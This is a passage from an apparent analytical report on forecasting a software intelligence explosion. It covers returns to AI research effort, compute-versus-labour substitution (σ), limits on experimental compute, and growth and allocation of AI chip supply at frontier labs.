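Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them, which the data barely constrain. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is reasonably accurate, but they say that the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which they regard as unrealistic. With r unchanged, Chan and colleagues' method gives about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

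The result depends just as much on the starting pace. The calculation begins at today's pace, but full automation would add millions of researchers and might speed up progress immediately. Forethought's rough guess is that software would then double every month or two. If the first doubling took 1.5 months, the whole schedule would be three times as fast. But the calculation also assumes that r stays the same through nine doublings, which would make software about 500 times better. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.

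### A test for partly automated research

Full automation has not happened yet, so a forecaster also needs a test for research that people and AI do together. Cunningham and colleagues get one by rearranging their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

All three are elasticities. Their product shows how much extra research effort a 1% increase brings back after one trip around the feedback loop.

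The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled each year. They assume that inputs have tripled too, because staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. These assumptions give a return of about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, based on how scores rise with training compute and assuming that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as the same proportional gain in compute. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

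The remaining quantity is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Over those 16 points, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 works out at 9% a point, compounded, whereas 15% a point would have meant about a ninefold gain.

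The 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period. Staff tend to overestimate the help they get, and people's work is only one input to research. If the true gain was 1.6-fold, as Ryan Greenblatt estimated, the figure is 3%. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But an average may also not show a recent rise. If the first eight points brought a 1.3-fold gain and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

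The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and their test gives a different answer for each one:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (pretraining only) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

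With tenfold growth, a response of 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up, and those inputs may have grown quickly recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models for internal use had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation cannot properly account for this because no lab publishes a breakdown of its research spending.

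### Mistaking more compute for better ideas

The return to research in this test covers every input, including researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, whereas r covers only labour and holds compute fixed. Adding researchers alone should achieve less than adding researchers and chips together, so r should be smaller. But Ho and Whitfill estimate r at 1.2 to 1.9, while Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1.

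Labour-only estimates probably credit researchers with some progress that growing compute made possible, and Ho and Whitfill's second method is further evidence of this. It uses the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers, and gives compute about two-thirds of the weight. Their figures imply a return of about 0.96, though the different periods and fields could explain part of the gap between this and the labour-only estimates. Their simplest correction for fixed experimental compute divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all of them below 1.

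Compute can distort the estimates in another way, because some ideas help only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings only small gains unless training uses a lot of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

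Suppose, as an extreme case, that capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but that quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute fixed at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes models ten times as capable. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. Historical data would show steady gains from better algorithms as long as compute kept growing, but those gains would stop when compute stopped growing.

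Cunningham and colleagues point out that the history may partly reflect what labs were looking for. A company that expects its compute to grow every year has little reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers might look for such methods and find them, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. We can't tell from the record how successful they would be.

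Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, so they undercount software progress. They may also overstate the growth in research effort, because academic research contributes to AI but has probably grown more slowly than research at the big labs. A more basic problem is that economists tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion might multiply the workforce a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited workforce could finish any amount of research at once, which ignores the limits on working in parallel.

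Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the same data. For example, a lab could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each team discovers. Researchers could also test how much of past progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms. But testing whether a method works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

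### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In the growth equation, a model that costs half as much to run counts the same as one that is twice as good at research. Tadepalli objects that this makes enough first-year computer science students equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Some tasks may be beyond weak researchers, however many work on them.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers has to cover a growing number of tasks.

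Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two on a logarithmic scale gives a return to research of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Measuring capability is harder because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses METR's records of how long people took on 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of the return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

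In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so the limit is more likely to be how much research the chips can support than which tasks AI can do. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Estimates of that growth differ more than tenfold, and the lowest, which excludes gains that depend on scale, would lower efficiency's return to about 0.1.

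The capability result is less secure than it looks, because only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours. Tadepalli had to extrapolate from those 15 to research projects that take months. The model also omits experimental compute, and it never reaches full automation because some tasks always remain for people. If AI became far better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out one of the main routes to an explosion in other forecasts.

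### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Even an accurate estimate of r could go out of date quickly if progress comes in growth spurts, with AI improving only some of the algorithms involved in training. In the earlier example, AI can speed up only half of the computation. The first doubling of that half's efficiency raises the efficiency of training as a whole by 33%, the second by 20% and the third by 11%. A forecaster who measured only the first doubling would overestimate the gains from the later ones.

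Some algorithms are also close to a natural ceiling. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve only twofold. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms in general, not just those used in AI. On large problems, close to half of the types of algorithm had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average.

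Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns fell more slowly. This result comes from one narrow task and a single run of the agents, so it is weak evidence about a whole lab. But it shows why cheap early gains are a poor guide to what a much larger automated workforce would achieve.

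Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that self-amplifying progress can stop. Burtsev's model compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. The feedback can be strong enough for a while and then become too weak as good ideas run out, unless a scientific breakthrough opens up new ones. The model also shows that speed is a poor test of whether progress is self-amplifying, because more money or compute can make progress faster without strengthening the feedback, and a self-amplifying loop can start too slowly for anyone to notice. We therefore can't tell from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast whether the company has passed the threshold for self-amplifying progress.

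Progress could also accelerate in AI research while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. Labs can train models intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. By contrast, Lambert's 2025 essay for Interconnects described AI as improving across many tasks rather than becoming superhuman in a few.

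If the narrow kind accelerates alone, AI could solve famous problems in mathematics and make its own training much cheaper while less well-defined work changes slowly. A forecaster who relied on coding and mathematics benchmarks would then expect effects on the rest of the economy too soon. But the gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything else.

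## Testing whether scarce compute for experiments caps progress

Most estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from years in which labs were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers would soar while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. AI research is largely experimental, and usually the only way to find out whether a change to a model helps is to test it in a training run. A million automated researchers could propose far more changes than a few thousand people can, but they would have to test them on the same chips.

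Better researchers would waste less of the computing power available for experiments, which would speed up progress for a while. Once they were learning all they could from each experiment, adding more researchers would achieve little. Progress would then slow, because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

### How the ceiling works

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it combines experimental compute, K, and research labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort, F:

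F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If σ is between 0 and 1, research needs both, and whichever is scarcer sets a limit on progress. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If σ is above 1, enough labour could make up for having almost no compute.

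If today's compute and labour are both set to 1 and given equal weights, F is also 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so as labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.7, this limit is 2^2.33, or about 5, so adding researchers without adding compute could make research at most about five times as fast.

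| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 17× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |

With ten times the labour, σ makes little difference to the speed-up. With a thousand times, roughly the increase if a lab went from a few thousand human researchers to a few million automated ones, the speed-up could be between 2 and 32 times, depending on σ. Moving σ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 16 to 512 times, and nobody has measured σ nearly that precisely.

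The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of half, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 falls from 5 to 2.6. If it has a weight of one-third, the ceiling rises to 13.

### The argument from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute would be a bottleneck. It takes its main number from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who in 2014 put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI concludes that if AI research is similar, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

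The article does not show how it got that figure, but the growth equation behind r gives a similar one. Suppose unlimited labour arrived tomorrow and research effort jumped to its ceiling of five times today's level. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles, so it would fall back to today's rate once software had improved fivefold. With software currently doubling every 4.5 months, the acceleration would last about five months, and the same improvement would take about ten months at today's pace.

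It is unclear how closely AI research resembles manufacturing. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI and uses manufacturing only as a starting point. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Published estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 0.7.

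Epoch AI also notes that among kinds of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had earlier reported a similar match between hardware and software more generally, and suggested that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. The match is some evidence that progress depends on compute, but the leading labs' staff also grew two- to threefold a year, and when all the inputs grow together, the same data can make any of them look essential.

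Epoch AI also argued that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which allows a rough check on σ. Ajeya Cotra calculated that doubling the overall pace would require three times the progress in methods. With σ at 1 and equal weights, that takes nine times the research labour. With σ at 0.7 it takes about 26 times, and with σ at 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough. So if AI labour did double the pace, very low values of σ are hard to defend. But METR's range of estimates includes almost no acceleration, which would fit even σ = 0.5.

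### Four labs and two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

The method uses prices to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between employees and compute. A lab that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will change its mix of employees and compute when one gets cheaper relative to the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the lab should use 2^σ times as much compute per employee. Plotting compute per employee against the ratio of wages to compute prices, both on logarithmic scales, should therefore give a line with slope σ.

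In the first model, the relevant input is the amount of research compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the labs increased their compute per employee so much that compute's share of spending rose. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean that labs can readily substitute researchers for compute.

The second model assumes that experiments must grow with frontier training runs to remain useful. It therefore counts the near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as the lab's research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because frontier training runs grew so quickly. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more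 near-frontier experiments.

| Version of the analysis | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price adjusted | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row deserves more attention than Whitfill and Wu give it. Better algorithms get more out of each hour on a chip, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price. Adjusting for this, assuming efficiency doubles every eight months, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed of progress. The ceiling would be high, at around 300 times today's speed with equal weights, and the estimate is only about one standard error from 1. Still, a reasonable change to one price series removes the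 finding that labour can replace compute without limit.

The data have worse problems. Labs rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every lab and in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second model depends on that number varying. It also puts the same training-compute data on both sides of the equation.

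An error in the ratio would be harmless if it were the same factor throughout, but there is little reason to expect that. The training compute series is based on published models and misses a great deal. It implies that OpenAI used roughly $30 million worth of research compute in 2024, whereas the company reportedly spent about $1 billion. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

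The method also assumes that labs can freely buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. A lab might gain more from a hundred excellent researchers than from chips that cost the same, but buy the chips because it can't find the researchers. Its spending would then be a poor guide to how well people can replace compute. Labs also could not hire researchers who think fifty times faster than people do, so even perfect spending records would leave out one of the main things automation might bring.

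The first model has the advantage of better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. That favours the second model, though only weakly, since adding a variable can make an estimate worse when both equations are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

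### Choosing better experiments

Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher. He finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible, partly because of what AI researchers have told him they could do with abundant help. This is a judgement about the question in dispute, so it is weak evidence by itself. The specific ways he expects researchers to get round a shortage of chips are easier to assess.

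One way to get more from limited compute is to choose experiments better. Researchers could think harder about which ideas to test, design more informative tests, and stop failing ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. These are only eight guesses, but they concern the quality of researchers, which the factory estimates leave out.

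There is some evidence that AI is getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared the decisions people and models made in AI research. Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. We can't tell from this comparison how many experiments a better decision saves.

Better selection of experiments also has a limit. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a researcher who could pick winners perfectly would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. Any further gain would require better ideas, or ideas that take less compute to test.

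### Learning from small runs

Labs already try out most ideas on small models to save compute, and Davidson suggests that automated researchers could extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of a lab's compute. This works only if ideas that help large models also show some sign of helping small ones.

Tadepalli's figures for gains that depend on scale come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues found that, together, the innovations they tested improved the efficiency of small models less than tenfold. An earlier statistical study had estimated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

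To explain the gap, they trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. None had more than 29 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 to reach a better one. If the trend held at larger scales, the advantage would have been about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels.

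The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The current version of the paper puts that total at 3,360-fold, about half the 6,930-fold that Tadepalli used. Such a large revision is a reason for caution about extrapolating this far from such small models.

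A lab that judged ideas only by small runs could therefore miss the best ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It was introduced in 2019 but tested mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only later. Josephson's team also tested innovations on a model of 165 million parameters. Three that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, while the biggest gains in the literature, of 10 to 50 times or more, came from innovations that needed large scale.

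This evidence weakens Davidson's case less than it first appears to, because Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using tiny models. They trained each design at several sizes and compared how fast it improved with size. An automated researcher could do the same. But the team knew in advance which design had won, while a lab has to pick the best design from many candidates, some of which may do worse than the existing method until the models are big enough.

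Extrapolation has also failed at a leading lab. In 2020, a team at OpenAI used relatively small runs to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between bigger models and more training data, and recommended too little data. Researchers at DeepMind corrected the recommendation in 2022. If labs had been following the original advice, the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models, but also to how the team had counted parameters and set up the start of training. Better researchers could have avoided some of the error without more chips.

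Josephson replies to Davidson that a leading lab's "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enormous by most other people's standards. Runs of that size may well be big enough to reveal ideas that depend on scale. This helps Davidson's case in the short run, because a lab whose compute stopped growing would still have a huge amount of it. The lab could still discover something like the transformer and get the gain available at its current scale, but it would lose the further gains from larger runs.

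Both studies also leave out post-training, where labs have made much of their recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. It is unclear whether discoveries of that kind show up in small runs.

### Making experiments cheaper

A more basic objection is that research needs compute only to run experiments. When a lab learns to train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on such models. Davidson argues that the number of experiments can therefore keep growing even without more chips.

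Whitfill and Wu worked out when progress would keep accelerating under full automation without this effect. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight has to exceed 1, so a labour weight of one-third would require r to be above 3. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

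Now let experiments get cheaper. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software lets a lab run δ% (delta) more useful experiments on the same chips. It can also run 1% more automated researchers. If δ is less than 1, the experiments increase more slowly than the researchers, and when σ is below 1 the slower of the two eventually sets the pace. The condition for progress to keep accelerating then becomes:

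δ × r > 1

If δ is 1, researchers and experiments grow together, σ no longer matters for the condition, and r only has to be above 1. If δ is 0.5, r has to be above 2. If δ is 0, no value of r is high enough. The central estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* range from about 1.2 to 1.9, so δ would have to be above 0.83 for the lowest estimate and above 0.53 for the highest.

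The value of δ depends partly on how the lab uses its improvements. If it keeps working on models of the same ability, the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as the compute its models need, and δ is close to 1. The lab can then run more AI researchers, but their ability stays the same. If it puts every improvement into a more capable frontier model and has to test new ideas at close to that scale, a useful experiment takes as much compute as before, and δ is close to 0. A lab could also alternate, first reducing the compute its existing AI researchers need, then using the larger workforce to build better ones.

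Davidson argues from history that δ is not close to 0. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but by the usual measures it did not.

The usual measures of progress may be misleading, though. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with size. But they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, with no improvement over time. Labs could therefore have found fewer new ideas while measured progress continued. We can't tell whether that happened, but the possibility makes steady measured progress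 much weaker evidence that labs can do without near-frontier experiments.

Davidson's own forecast makes a bottleneck quite possible. Forethought reports his estimate of a 10–40% chance that, despite limited compute, software improvements alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He expects any ceiling to matter mainly in the later stages. But at just a thousand times today's labour, σ = 0.83 gives a speed-up of about 10, compared with 32 for σ = 1, so a bottleneck could reduce the speed by two-thirds fairly early on.

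### What a lab could measure

A lab could estimate σ by extending the trial that Ho and Whitfill proposed to randomly assign labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, and also a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is for a lab to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

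However, questions about doubling would reveal little about σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour raises output by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.38 if it is 0.7, and 1.41 if it is 1. No manager can guess that precisely, and in an experiment, differences between teams would hide the effect. With a hundred times the labour, the factors are 2.0, 3.7 and 10, which would be easy to tell apart. A lab can't increase its human staff that much for a test, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many agents as others.

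A lab could also cut some teams' compute to a tenth while leaving their labour unchanged. Output would fall to 18% of normal if σ is 0.5, 24% if it is 0.7, and 32% if it is 1. This test would need almost no extra chips, but the teams would need months to adapt. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and a trial lasting a few weeks would miss that adjustment.

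Measuring δ requires a different experiment. The lab could limit teams to runs using, say, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the compute in a frontier training run, then test their best ideas at a much larger scale. It should also scale up a random sample of the ideas the teams rejected. Otherwise it would learn how often ideas that look good in small runs fail at scale, but not how often small runs lead teams to reject something like the transformer.

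A lab could make a first estimate of δ from its existing records. For each change that made it into a released model, the lab could look up how much compute the deciding experiment used and compare this with the size of the frontier run at the time. If the two have grown at the same rate for years, δ is probably low. If researchers now settle the same kinds of question with a shrinking fraction of the frontier run, δ is higher. The lab would have to repeat the estimate as its models improved, since automated researchers might learn to get more from small experiments than people did.

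## Counting the compute labs can get and how they divide it

A ceiling on research speed is calculated for a fixed stock of chips, but labs receive new chips all the time. They also choose how to divide their chips among experiments, training runs, automated researchers and customers. To judge whether compute will slow an intelligence explosion, a forecaster has to estimate how fast a lab's compute can grow and how much of it will go to research.

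Chips vary in power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these would have been running by then if installation takes three months, and around 12 million if it takes six.

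### How fast supply is growing

According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and that surge still raises the average growth rate for the stock.

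Sales are the better guide to the future, because the growth of the stock eventually matches theirs. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents were new that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, 2026 adds 33 million and the stock reaches 53 million, or 2.7 times the previous total. The next year adds 83 million, and the stock grows 2.6-fold to about 137 million. A forecaster who simply extended the 3.3-fold trend would expect 218 million by then, about 60% too many. (The calculation ignores chips that wear out.)

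### Chips, buildings, power and money

Each input has its own lead time, and the slowest one sets the limit.

| Input | Lead time | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | About 16 weeks before shipment | AI used about 12% of advanced production in 2025 |
| Fast memory | At least 8 weeks before shipment | AI used over 90% of supply; memory is 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components |
| Packaging | About 8 weeks before shipment | AI used over 90% of capacity |
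| Data centre with power | Up to two years for the largest | Record power at one site doubles every 10 months |
| Money | Mostly up front | $38 billion per gigawatt; AI investment near $1 trillion a year |

Packaging joins the logic chips, which do the calculations, to the memory that feeds them data. Since AI used nearly all of the world's memory and packaging capacity but little of its logic production, Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The lead times in the table are for existing factories, and expanding factories takes longer. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 but only 1.9-fold in 2025. More powerful chips have made up for some of this slowdown. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips than in the second quarter, and their total computing power was twice as high.

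The chips also need buildings and electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, then at the price per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the extra ten would cost about $385 billion. A site with a large power connection and permits is much harder to find than empty land. Anthropic has therefore spread one expansion over five sites, so that several developers can build at the same time.

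Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but slow compared with an intelligence explosion. If software progress accelerated sharply next month, the labs would have to rely for most of the following year on chips and buildings already ordered.

Money may become a limit later. The biggest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June, Epoch AI expected these companies' total investment to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year, after which further growth would depend on savings or borrowing.

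Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how much compute labs can get. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lend to separate companies that buy the chips or build the data centres, and Anthropic's payments for using them repay the debt.

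That seems right for now, but the investors were not relying on Anthropic alone. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion available for chips, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. If labs need several times as much money, they will need either more guarantors or lenders willing to bear more of the risk.

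### Why training compute is likely to grow more slowly

The leading labs' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the AI chips in operation, and the five best-equipped labs probably used less than half. The remaining chips ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and other companies' language models.

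That leaves room to expand for only a few years. Suppose the two leaders have 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. From then on, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple compute each year would then require investment to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

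Compute would still grow if investment stopped rising. Suppose that, in the earlier example, spending levels off after 2026 and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, roughly the historical rate. The stock of compute would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running.

Frontier training runs face a tighter limit. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than even OpenAI's total compute. A lab can sustain that growth only by giving each run a larger share of its chips or more time.

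We can roughly estimate the effect of a slowdown by assuming, as before, that better methods and growing training compute each contribute half of AI progress. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, its contribution would fall to 57% of its old rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, and overall progress would be about 22% slower. To compensate, methods would have to improve about 1.4 times as fast as before, even though compute for experiments would probably be growing more slowly too.

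### Where the chips go inside a lab

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion, with the rest going to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Similarly, Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3, according to Lambert's 2025 essay for Interconnects, although many of the others were used for work unrelated to language models.

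The 10% is a rough estimate. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total bill with its own estimates of the cost of training the models OpenAI released. The 90% therefore includes any large run that produced nothing worth releasing, so that money may not all have gone to small tests.

Still, a lab could not free up much compute for research by cutting back on final training runs. Halving the compute for those runs would raise the rest of OpenAI's 2024 research budget by only about 6%. Serving customers takes much more compute than final runs do. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

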